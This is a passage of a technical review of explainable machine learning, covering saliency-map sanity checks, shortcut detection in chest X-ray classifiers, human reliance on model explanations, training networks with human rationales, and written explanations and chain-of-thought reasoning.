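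Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without the disease, the swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

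They also found that some shortcuts could still work on X-rays from a new hospital. In both collections, sick and healthy patients were positioned differently in the image, so a network could use position and still do fairly well on the new X-rays. Maps can reveal this kind of shortcut when an OOD test score doesn't. Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the networks' design had little effect, while better data had a large one.

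### Maps that ignore the network

In all these cases, the map was useful because it depended on what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether this is true of maps in general. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change completely.

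When layers of the network were randomized, maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that scores larger regions of a picture. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed. Maps from a third group of methods still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, but they no longer matched the original maps on which pixels counted for or against the answer.

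Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. A simple program that traces the edges in a picture, without using any network, produced similar-looking maps. Such maps are plausible, since a person would also point to the bird or the digit, but they are not faithful to how the network decided.

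*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the images. When it used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a clearly different map for a random one, so it passed. When an image has a single object on a plain background, a map may have little else to highlight. The original result is still a good reason not to judge a map by its appearance, and researchers continue to use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the map is correct.

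### Shortcuts that users didn't expect

Users also have to draw the right conclusion from a faithful map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added shortcuts to pictures of hands, knees and dogs, using a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to a picture changed the network's answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

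They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network for classifying dog breeds. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: an attribution map, a measure of how strongly the network responded to a concept chosen in advance (such as stripes), or the training pictures that most influenced an answer. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

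| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the defective network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods were ineffective for people who didn't know what to look for. That slightly understates the maps' effect, since people who saw them rated the defective network a point lower than the sound one. But a rating of 3 would hardly stop anyone from using it. The influential training pictures didn't help, because they made people equally doubtful of both networks.

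A person using a map to confirm a suspected shortcut needs to choose a picture that contains the shortcut, and someone who doesn't suspect the hospital tag has no reason to do that. Maps can also falsely suggest a shortcut. When a picture contained the tag, the maps often highlighted it even for sound networks that didn't use it. DeGrave and colleagues' swaps guard against this error because they test the network directly.

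Background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, because a map shows where a network gets its evidence, and blur isn't a separate object that a map could highlight. This matters in practice because *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely shared collection of chest X-rays. It used networks that were each built to detect one particular shortcut, so there too someone had to think of the shortcut first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

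### An explanation can fail when the model doesn't

Even a user who understands an explanation correctly may be misled later. An explanation is usually simpler than the model, so it must misdescribe the model's behavior in some cases. If those cases are rare in the training distribution, people may not notice the errors until the situation changes.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, states this as a theorem. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $A$ a set of inputs on which the explanation is wrong. To describe a shift toward $A$, mix the old distribution with inputs drawn only from $A$, giving the latter a weight of $\lambda$:

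$$\widetilde P=(1-\lambda)P+\lambda P(\cdot\mid A)$$

Suppose that using the explanation in place of the model raises the average error by at least $\delta$ on $A$, and that over the whole training distribution the two error rates differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. After the shift, the explanation's error rate exceeds the model's by at least

$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

Li compares the explanation with a model that represents the truth. The same mathematics applies to an explanation of any network if "error" is defined as disagreement with the network.

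Suppose a network tells cows from camels by ground color in daylight, but by shape at night. Someone explains the network with the rule "green ground means cow, any other ground means camel". In training, 1% of the pictures show cows at night, on ground that looks black. The network labels these "cow" and the rule labels them "camel", but the two agree on the other 99%, so the rule looks like a very good explanation.

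A farmer then uses the network with a camera that also runs at night, and pictures of cows at night become 40% of the input. The rule now predicts the wrong answer for 40% of the pictures. In the theorem's terms, $\delta$ is 1, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ is about 0.394, so the guaranteed difference is about 38%. The exact figure is slightly higher because the theorem allows for the explanation doing better than the model elsewhere. The network may be right about all of these cows, in which case a farmer who trusts the explanation would switch the network off at night for no reason.

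Li calls the required shift modest, which is only partly true. The explanation's error grows in proportion to the share of inputs it gets wrong, so a 40% error requires a large shift. If cows at night made up 5% of the pictures, the rule would be wrong on 5% of them. The theorem shows that a good match on familiar inputs can't rule out a bad match later, a limitation test scores share, but it doesn't show that a shift toward $A$ is likely. Li proposes combining many explanations that work about equally well. That should help if they are wrong about different inputs, but not if nearly all of them ignore the night pictures.

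LIME's explanations are especially exposed to this problem, since each one fits the model only around a single input.

### Deciding when to overrule a model

Many proposals for using AI safely let a person overrule the model. In a yes-or-no task, this helps only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. Finding such cases is hard when the model is right 90% of the time, but easier on unfamiliar inputs, where it makes more mistakes. Explanations might help people find those mistakes.

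*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) used three prediction tasks, with 1,296 online workers for each. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a biography. The models for the first two tasks had trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and the model for the third had trained only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies.

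| Task | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important words or facts highlighted. Others could also change a fact, such as the defendant's age, and watch the prediction change. On familiar cases, people with any of this help did worse than the model alone. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people never did significantly better than the model.

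Much of that improvement came from the model getting worse. In the task about release terms, people were also less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones. But the same was equally true of participants who saw no predictions or explanations, so it isn't evidence that the explanations helped people spot mistakes. Participants who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than those who didn't.

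The interactive explanations didn't improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but in the two tasks about defendants, people found them more useful than the plain highlights. Liu and colleagues had no group that saw the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the predictions. The workers it tested also had no experience of the courts, and their unaided accuracy on the younger defendants was only slightly better than chance, so they had little knowledge with which to correct the model's mistakes.

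*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same difficulty in human-AI teams more generally. Across more than 100 experiments, teams did worse on average than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new experiments and update the analysis with little human involvement, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so this doesn't establish that teams have become worse.

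These averages cover all kinds of tasks, most of them presumably with familiar inputs, and the standard is demanding. A doctor's result with a model counts as a loss if the model alone would have done better, even if the doctor would have done worse without it. Still, the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggests that the team should gain if a shift makes the model worse than the person and the person notices.

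Recent work measures that more directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has people answer before and after they see the AI's advice. They should keep their first answer if it was right and the advice is wrong, and change it if it was wrong and the advice is right. When the first answer and the advice agree, the result doesn't show how much the person relies on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists separate measures for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. Both are necessary, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything, as the influential training pictures did in the dog experiment, would look like a success if researchers measured only how often people follow bad advice.

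### Explanations that a doctor can check

Defenders of explanations can reply that the people in these experiments had no way to check the explanations they were given. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that explanations help users see when a model is failing to generalize, and their main example involves experts. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which any doctor would find suspicious. The researchers who built the model examined the data and concluded that patients with asthma had probably done better because they got fast, intensive treatment. The model was accurate on the usual test, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't had that treatment.

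This model's prediction is a sum of separate contributions from facts such as age and asthma, and from some pairs of facts. A person can view each contribution as a graph, and a doctor can correct the model by setting the effect of asthma to zero. The explanation is the model itself rather than a simpler substitute, so it matches the model's predictions in every case.

The 15 students Liu and colleagues interviewed before their main experiment lacked such expertise. One overruled the model because a drug offense seemed "not something serious". Another couldn't see why the model associated violent offenses with keeping the terms of release. The researchers suggest that people accused of serious crimes may behave more carefully, but the participants had no way to tell whether this pattern was real or a mistake. Weld and Bansal themselves cite evidence that people find a claim more believable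 just because it comes with an explanation.

The successes fit this reply fairly well. The online workers knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and DeGrave and colleagues knew that a letter at the edge of an X-ray isn't a symptom. But in most of these cases people were also examining a model before use, with time to compare many explanations and often to edit the inputs. The successes are therefore good evidence that explanations help people inspect models, but much weaker evidence that they help someone decide during a shift whether the model is wrong about a patient.

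Weld and Bansal's readable model works well only with a moderate number of facts that each mean something to a doctor. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing, so for images people still depend on approximate explanations or on changing what the network learns.

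## Training models to use the right evidence, 2017 to 2026

In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers corrected a text classifier by deleting words such as "Posting" from its training messages. A background such as grass is harder to delete from photographs, because it covers different pixels in each one and a person marking it will sometimes get the edges wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed using a penalty instead of deletion. A person marks the parts of some training examples that shouldn't matter, and training penalizes the network for responding to them.

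### A penalty for the wrong evidence

Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the method minimizes

$$L=-\sum_n\log\hat y_n(\text{correct})+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_n(k)\right)^2$$

The first sum is the usual prediction loss. $\hat y_n(k)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and the loss is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second sum is the penalty. In it, $x_{nd}$ is one part of the example, such as a pixel, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the slope of the network's output as that part changes, and these slopes together form a simple attribution map. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

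Thrun and Mitchell's networks also learned from slopes in the 1990s, but those slopes came from previously trained networks. In Ross and colleagues' method, a person specifies only which slopes should be zero. The method doesn't require large slopes on the relevant parts of the input, because a network that is sure of its answer can properly have small slopes there too.

Suppose a model has two inputs, shape and ground, each +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score to a probability of "cow" with $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Its weights are 0.5 for shape and 2 for ground, so it already relies more on the ground, which is the shortcut. For a training photograph of a cow on grass, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 92.4%.

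To keep the arithmetic short, let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the squared slope of the score with respect to ground. That slope is simply the ground weight, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 × 2², or 0.4. One training step of size 1 then does two things:

1. The prediction loss raises both weights by the remaining error, 1 − 0.924 = 0.076, because both inputs pointed to the right answer.
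2. The penalty lowers the ground weight by 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4.

The new weights are 0.576 for shape and 1.676 for ground. Because the ground weight is smaller, the probability for the same photograph falls to 90.5%. This leaves a larger error, so the next step raises the shape weight by 0.095, compared with 0.066 without the penalty.

| Training steps on the same photograph | Weights without penalty (shape, ground) | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand | Weights with penalty (shape, ground) | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
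|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 2.00 | 18% | 0.50, 2.00 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.58, 2.08 | 18% | 0.58, 1.68 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.99, 2.49 | 18% | 1.56, 0.69 | 70% |

The model never trained on a cow on sand. Without the penalty, the weights on shape and ground rise together because nothing in the photograph favors shape over ground, so the model still gets a cow on sand wrong.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because a model that relies on the shortcut also scores well on held-out photographs from the same mix. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the prediction loss are about the same size. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

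### Gray squares beside handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues put a small gray square in a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network got 96% on digits without squares, and penalizing attribution on the squares raised accuracy to about that level.

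The method could also reduce the number of labeled examples needed. In a task with tiny colored pictures, a network needed nearly 10,000 labeled examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel outside the corners as irrelevant. In the same task, about 1,000 marked examples were enough to make a network switch from one valid rule to another, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

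The results are impressive, but the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mark. In the digit pictures, they had added the shortcut themselves, and it never overlapped with anything the network needed.

### Better maps without better diagnoses

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tried such methods on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They compared Ross and colleagues' penalty with GradMask, a similar penalty on the slopes, and with ActDiff, which doesn't use an attribution map. ActDiff runs each picture through the network twice, once unchanged and once with the pixels outside the marked region shuffled, and penalizes differences between the network's internal responses to the two versions.

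In one task, 90% of the training X-rays with pneumonia came from one camera view, and most of the test X-rays with pneumonia came from the opposite view. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Map overlap is the area shared by the map's most strongly highlighted pixels and the region a doctor marked, divided by the total area the two cover.

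| Method | AUC after the shift | Map overlap after the shift | AUC when view and disease were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

GradMask produced the best maps, but the network trained with it diagnosed no better than chance. The method seems to have stopped the network from using the view without teaching it to recognize the disease. The network trained with ActDiff diagnosed much better, though its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. ActDiff also lowered AUC by 16 points when there was no shortcut to remove.

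A likely reason is that the view changes how the lungs themselves look, so a network could attend only to the lungs and still use the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues note that none of the methods is guaranteed to remove a misleading cue inside the marked region. However, in a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, GradMask and ActDiff improved the maps and raised the AUC from 0.70 to about 0.74. The samples were small and the shifts severe, so the safest conclusion is that a better map doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis.

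Even a gain in accuracy may not come from the rationales. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examined networks that answer questions about pictures and learn from people's markings of the important regions. When the researchers replaced those markings with random ones, accuracy improved about as much, even when the random markings changed with each pass through the data. The extra training signal improved accuracy, apparently without any help from people's knowledge of which regions mattered.

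Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined several uses of the markings in *VisFIS*, a method that passed this test. It improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions by up to 4.7 points on one collection, and random markings didn't produce the gain. They also found that plausible maps were associated with accurate answers only when the maps were also faithful.

### Clothes on photographs of frogs and trucks

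In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the parts of this combined method separately to see which uses of a rationale help. They pasted images of clothes, shoes and bags from the Fashion-MNIST dataset onto CIFAR-10 photographs of subjects such as frogs and trucks. The network had to name the pasted item, and the rationale was that item's exact outline.

Each set of 20,000 training pictures contained one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the upper left corner, a background that went with the item, or a color cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the shifted test it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten kinds of item. The researchers trained two kinds of network, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, and compared four ways of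 using the rationale.

| Name | What training does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Blanks out everything except the item and trains for the same answer | The picture |
| Uncertainty | Covers the item and trains for equal probabilities for all ten answers | The picture |
| Invariance | Penalizes attribution outside the item | The map |
| Alignment | Penalizes any mismatch between the map and the item's outline | The map |

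Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the two methods that constrain maps raised it by at most 1.6. But those two made the maps look much better, increasing the share of attribution that fell on the item by up to 14 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped. The benefits didn't add up when all four methods were combined, and the combination often reduced accuracy on pictures like those in training.

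Results differed greatly between settings, which the averages don't show. None of the methods helped noticeably when the training pictures had no shortcut, and there was little to correct when the shortcut was weak. Sufficiency produced the clearest gains, on pictures with corner squares and on pictures whose backgrounds nearly always matched the item. The vision transformer showed the same pattern but had less room for improvement.

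These figures are also close to a best case, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for each setting and reported the one that did best on the shifted test itself. Someone building a model without labeled pictures from the new situation couldn't choose that way, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison of training methods showed how much such a choice can matter.

The researchers tested what the networks used by showing them pictures of the item alone and of the shortcut alone. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the networks toward the item. The researchers measured the maps' faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their attribution scores and checking how soon the answer changed. When the square matched the item 95% of the time, the combined method improved accuracy, increased reliance on the item and made the maps look better, but it also made them less faithful.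 Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps had shifted further toward the item than the network's behavior had. Someone inspecting those maps would underestimate how much the network still relied on the square.

They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it directly. A map that falls on the item is some evidence that the network uses the item, but it is weaker evidence if training rewarded the network for producing such a map.

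### Why a square can be masked and a color cast can't

The square in the corner of the image and the handbag occupy different pixels, so blanking out everything but the bag removes the square. A network trained on the resulting images can't use the square.

A red cast changes every pixel, including those of the bag, so the bag is still red after the same masking. If red was associated with bags in training, the network can still classify the image as a bag from color alone. Its attribution map could lie entirely on the bag even if it ignored the bag's shape, so penalizing attribution outside the outline wouldn't expose the problem. Penalizing attribution inside the outline would suppress the use of shape as well. Accordingly, sufficiency gave weaker and less consistent gains with color casts. The map methods' gains were also small, but came closer to those from sufficiency.

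Even when the shortcut is easy to separate, a slope describes only small changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, give a bound that makes this limitation clear. If only the background changes, by an amount $\Delta$, the change in the model's output is at most

$$g\,\Delta+\frac{\kappa}{2}\Delta^2$$

$g$ is the slope with respect to the background at the original picture, and $\kappa$ is the maximum rate at which the slope can change between pictures. Map training can bring $g$ down to zero. But if $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the background changes by 2 units, the bound still allows the output to change by 1, which is enough to take the model from certain of "cow" to certain of "camel". Replacing grass with sand is a large change, so a zero slope at the original grassy picture gives little protection unless $\kappa$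 is also small.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, identify the same weakness. They argue that map penalties work only if training also makes the model very smooth, which hurts its performance. They got better results by altering the parts of the input marked as irrelevant and training the model to withstand those changes. ActDiff and Sufficiency also train on altered pictures, which may be why they changed models' behavior more than the map penalties did.

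### Larger gains in other studies

Some recent papers report larger gains than Dembinsky and colleagues did. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) black out everything in a picture except the rationale and record the network's internal features for the blacked-out version. They then train an extra layer to bring the features of the whole picture closer to the recorded ones. This method is closer to Sufficiency than to a map penalty.

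One task was to distinguish simple drawings of foxes and cats that differ only in head shape. Another used photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. In some versions, a square's position or color indicated the correct answer in training but not in the test.

| Training pictures | Labels only | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawings | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
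| 1,000 drawings | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 100 drawings with shortcut | 57.0% | 60.1% | 72.7% |
| 1,000 drawings with shortcut | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 60 bird photographs | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 60 bird photographs with shortcut | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The drawings allow a direct comparison between explanations and more examples. Without a shortcut in the drawings, training on ten times as many labeled examples raised accuracy by about 22 points, more than rationales did. When there was a shortcut, the extra drawings raised accuracy by only three points because they contained it too. Rationales for the original 100 drawings raised it by about 16. These were very small networks trained from scratch, and a network with broad pretraining would probably need less help to recognize a fox's head.

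Medina and colleagues' eX2L, which did well on the hard dog pictures, does constrain attribution maps, by penalizing overlap between those of its breed and background networks. The fairest comparison is with GroupDRO, because both methods sample evenly across combinations of breed and background. GroupDRO concentrates on whichever combination has the highest error. On the hard pictures, eX2L averaged 4.5 points more than GroupDRO. On the worst combination, eX2L scored 66.3% and GroupDRO 54.4%, though eX2L's score varied widely over its three runs. GroupDRO was slightly better on the easy pictures.

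Much of eX2L's success depended on the even sampling. In preliminary tests on Waterbirds, the version that later did best on the hard dog pictures scored 85.7% on the worst combination with even sampling and 53.4% with random sampling. The measure of overlap also mattered. Of five versions tested on the hard dog pictures, two scored above 80%, and the other three did worse than ordinary training, scoring between 61% and 76%.

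The 37% gain that Chen and colleagues advertise is in accuracy on pictures that an attacker has altered with barely visible noise. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from training on such pictures, since removing the explanation term made little difference. On one collection, accuracy under attack was 98.2% with the term and 97.3% without it.

Their OOD results are more relevant here. They trained on each of four photograph collections and tested on the other three. Averaged over the 12 combinations, accuracy was 65.9% with their method and 61.5% with ordinary training. But this version used a grayscale copy of the picture as its guide instead of a human rationale, on the theory that contrast tends to mark out objects. When they substituted human-labeled guides for one training collection, accuracy on the other three rose by a further 2, 6 and 10 points. That is encouraging, although a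 different way of making the maps, with no human input, also added between 2 and 5 points.

*Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports mixed results, which are more typical. Training a model so that the difference between its maps for two answers matched human markings raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651, but it didn't help on familiar data or in the other generalization tests.

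Most of these results are compatible. Rationales help most when the network would otherwise rely on a strong shortcut, when that shortcut lies outside the marked region, and when training changes the network's input rather than only its map. Tao and Shokri's tasks also have little data, which leaves more room for improvement. eX2L fits this pattern less well, since it constrains maps and still did better than GroupDRO on the hard pictures. Running it on Dembinsky and colleagues' pictures would help show whether it is a real exception, provided that every method used the same sampling, random rationales served as a control, and settings were chosen without labels from the shifted test.

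### What a rationale costs

Tao and Shokri priced a label at 1.2 cents per picture and a marked region at 3.6 cents. At those prices, 100 fox and cat drawings with both labels and marked regions cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy, while 500 with labels alone cost $6 and gave 75.4%. The advantage disappeared with more data. Labels and marked regions for 500 drawings cost $24 and gave 87.4%, while labels alone for 1,500 cost $18 and gave 88.1%. These prices are for ordinary online workers, and a radiologist's time costs far more. Photographs or X-rays in which a shortcut no longer predicts the label might also cost far more.

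The larger difficulty is that someone has to know which evidence is right. Ross and colleagues partly avoid this by training one network, marking whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, training another, and repeating. An expert then picks the network that relies on the most sensible evidence, which is easier than specifying the right evidence in advance. With the gray squares, the second network recovered the lost accuracy, but by the last round some networks were using the squares again.

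A person who marks the right evidence doesn't need to foresee every shortcut. For example, outlining the lungs on an X-ray excludes letters at the edge of the image, even if nobody has noticed them. But an outline only marks a place, so it doesn't exclude differences in sharpness or contrast, which also affect the lung area. To rule those out, a person has to name the property that shouldn't matter.

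## Explanations written in words, 2018 to 2026

A written explanation can name a property, such as the sharpness of an X-ray, as easily as a place. In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences relate, with explanations people wrote of why each label was right. If one sentence says a fisherman is using a cellphone on his boat and the other says he is asleep there, the label is "contradiction", and the explanation might be that nobody uses a phone while asleep.

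Researchers have since used written explanations in three ways. A model can learn to produce them during training, read them alongside the examples in a prompt, or write its own reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) points out that an explanation can supply information that a model lacks or specify the task more fully. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ImageNet networks lacked that fuller specification. A chain of thought can't supply missing facts because the model writes it, but it may help the model use what it knows, as explaining helped the people who sorted robots.

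### Agents that learned to predict explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on a deliberately underspecified task. They trained agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward, to choose the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. During training, that object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to find it. In the test, one object had the odd color, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, so the agent's choice revealed which feature it used.

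One group of agents learned from the reward alone. Three other groups also had to predict short explanations, which mentioned only color for one group, only shape for another and only texture for the last. A program wrote these explanations. Some described the object in front of the agent, and others gave the reason a choice was right or wrong after the agent had made it. The agents never received the explanations as input, and the reward did not favor the feature that the explanations mentioned.

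In the test, the agents mostly chose by color without explanations, but with explanations they chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time.

This is unusually direct evidence that explanations can change how a system generalizes. The reward fit all three rules equally well, so more of the same training would not have favored shape over color. The groups differed only in the words they had to predict, and those words determined which rule they followed in a situation that training had left open. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that predicting the words shapes the network's internal features. To predict "square", a network has to represent shape, which then becomes easier to use when choosing an object.

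However, the experiment shows only that explanations can influence which feature an agent follows, whether or not that feature is the right one. Agents given color explanations followed color just as reliably, so an explanation that described a shortcut would presumably teach the agent to use it. The experiment also had only three training runs per group.

Extra training signals can help regardless of their content, and even random markings helped networks that answered questions about pictures. In Lampinen and colleagues' other odd-one-out tasks, though, explanations unrelated to the room gave no benefit, and explanations of objects in the room helped less when they ignored what the agent was doing. Training agents to reconstruct the whole picture was no substitute for explanations either, even though a picture carries far more information than a sentence.

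In the most demanding tasks, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. It had three trials with a magic wand that could change an object's color, shape or texture, then a final trial without the wand for ten times the reward. Agents that trained with explanations such as "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares" learned to experiment with the wand, and agents that trained on rewards alone did not. Once trained, they could find the relevant feature without explanations, which is more useful in an unfamiliar situation than knowing which feature mattered in an earlier one.

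These agents started without any language and needed many repetitions of similar explanations, whereas a person can often use a single new sentence. The program that wrote the explanations also always had access to the right answer. Results were less encouraging in language tasks, where, according to Lampinen and colleagues, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* found no improvement from using explanations as training targets, though looking up relevant past explanations did help.

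### Explanations inside a prompt

A large language model has already learned what "square" means, so it can use an explanation in a prompt without further training. In 2022 Lampinen and another group of colleagues reported that adding explanations to the examples in a prompt improved the answers of large models but not of small ones.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from different sources. It tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, all well behind the best models of 2026. Each prompt contained six worked examples, taken from questions the same model had got wrong without any examples. The explanations were written by the model itself, by people (for two of the tasks), or by GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

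| Task | Examples without explanations | No examples, step-by-step reasoning | Model's own explanations | People's explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations | o3-mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.1% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 59.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 75.2% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
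| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 80.6% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgments | 61.9% | 64.8% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Math word problems | 72.4% | 80.9% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

Explanations from another model helped greatly with sarcasm and logic. On the first two tasks, hardly any explanations helped, including those people wrote. The models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks, even though the models had the right answers when writing them.

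Dhaini and colleagues tested how much the content of the explanations mattered by attaching the wrong ones to the examples. Swapping explanations within a task lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on who wrote them. Explanations from a different task lowered it by 7.5 points.

The match between example and explanation matters, but wrong explanations could still be much better than none. On the sarcasm task, accuracy in this comparison was 81.6% with o3-mini's explanations and about 75.5% when they were swapped between examples. The lower figure is still far above the 58.7% for examples without explanations, and almost the same as the 75.2% for models asked to reason step by step. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the examples differently. The prompts with explanations also told the model to write its own, which may account for a good part of the benefit.

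The test questions came from the same tasks as the examples, so these results don't show whether explanations in a prompt help with unfamiliar inputs.

### Familiar steps in new combinations

Writing out steps could help a model with an unfamiliar task if the steps are familiar. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen an English sentence with its German translation. Translating directly into German would require a skill the model never learned, but if it writes the French first, it needs only the two skills it has.

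They prove a bound on the error of such a chain, which in simplified form is

$$R_{\text{task}}\;\le\;C\,k\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

$R_i$ is the model's average loss on step $i$, $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model writes at each step, and $C$ is a constant. A model that does well on every step must therefore do reasonably well on the whole task, even if it has never seen it. The sum can still grow with the number of steps, because an early mistake can carry through to the answer.

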